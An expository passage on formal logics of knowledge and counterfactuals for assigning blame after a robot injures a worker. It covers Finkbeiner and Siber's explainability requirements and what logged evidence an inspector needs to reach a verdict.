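After an injury, this log is enough to convict under the known-safe rule, because the robot breaks that rule in both run 1 and run 3. A conviction under the knowing-harm rule would need more evidence, because the robot saw the worker in only one of those runs. Recording whether the robot checked its sensor would settle both undecided cases.

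A conviction under the knowing-harm rule requires the monitor m to know that the robot knew. The formula for this begins with K_m and contains K_r, so its alternation depth is 2. If the robot and the monitor both have perfect recall, the general memory bound rises from polynomial to exponential.

A recorded run can also show that the model is wrong, but only by showing that it has too few runs. If the log reads "seen out, open, harm", it fits none of the eight runs, so either the sensor is less reliable than the modeller assumed or something else can injure the worker. The trace of run 3, by contrast, fits both the eight-run model and the one in which the tunnel is never empty, so it gives no reason to choose between them.

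### Requiring that an explanation be available

Designers can require in advance that a system leave enough information behind. Finkbeiner and Siber study such requirements for explanations, which they treat as an intended flow of information about what would have happened otherwise. Their logic combines time, knowledge and counterfactual conditionals in the style of the philosopher David Lewis. "If φ had been true, ψ would have been true" means, roughly, that among the traces where φ holds, ψ holds on those most similar to the actual trace.

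In their example, a recruiter wants a certain gender for a certain job (accounting, sales or IT), and an applicant gets an offer only if both attributes match. The applicant and the recruiter choose at the same time. The applicant learns afterwards what the recruiter wanted in only one of the system's two versions. Suppose a woman applies for IT when the recruiter wants a woman for sales. She would have received an offer if she had applied for sales. If the recruiter's preference stays hidden, however, she is like the person in front of the safe. She knows that some choice would have worked but not which one, because the recruiter may have wanted an accountant, as far as she knows.

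The first version meets a requirement that Finkbeiner and Siber call *internal counterfactual explainability*: whenever the applicant gets no offer, she knows of particular attributes that would have led to one. This result depends on which alternatives the model includes. If it excludes traces on which the applicant's gender is different, because she cannot act on an explanation based on her gender, the first version fails the requirement too.

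The applicant can influence the outcome equally well in both versions, since she learns the recruiter's preference only after choosing. Explainability is thus about ex post knowledge, which was a poor basis for blame. It is more useful as a requirement on the evidence available to an inspector. Write g for the formula with "once" above, which is true if the robot has opened the valve knowing that this would cause harm. A requirement constructed for illustration is then

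always(harm → (K_m g ∨ K_m ¬g)).

After every injury, inspector m must know whether the robot caused it knowingly. In the eight-run model, seeing valve movements and injuries is not enough for this unless m also sees whether the robot checked its sensor. A designer can learn this from the model before anyone gets hurt and add a record of sensor checks.

Finkbeiner and Siber prove that an algorithm can check any formula of their logic on a system with finitely many states. They translate the formula into a first-order logic that can express that two points on different traces occur at the same time. It can also express everything that HyperLTL and the linear-time logic of knowledge can. The time and memory their method needs can grow as a tower of exponentials with the nesting depth of counterfactual and knowledge operators, but useful requirements usually nest only a few. Finkbeiner and Siber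 have not yet built a practical tool.

### What evidence a verdict needs

Every rule except the outcome rule requires evidence of the robot's local state when it acted, and the missed-opportunity rule also requires evidence of its local state at the start. These rules also depend on which other runs were possible, which can't be determined from a log of the run in question.

Under the knowing-harm rule, the defence again has the easier task. If the maintenance records contain one day on which the robot skipped the check and opened the valve into an empty tunnel, then run 7 is possible, so the robot in run 3 did not know that it would injure anyone. No number of days with the worker inside would prove that the tunnel is never empty. To prove that, the prosecution would need something that rules out an empty tunnel, such as a switch that powers the robot only while somebody is inside.

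Under the known-safe rule, the defence instead has to exclude every run in which the robot had the same information and opening the valve caused harm. It might rely on a door that locks the tunnel whenever the valve can open, or on a sensor whose specification rules out the relevant errors.

The source code of a programmed controller determines its local states, and the code and a description of the tunnel together determine the transitions. A trained neural network comes with no such list of local states. If the network is a language model and the system kept no other information, investigators can treat the saved text it received just before it acted as its local state. They still have to determine which situations could have produced the same text, and there is usually no finite list of those for a model checker to label.
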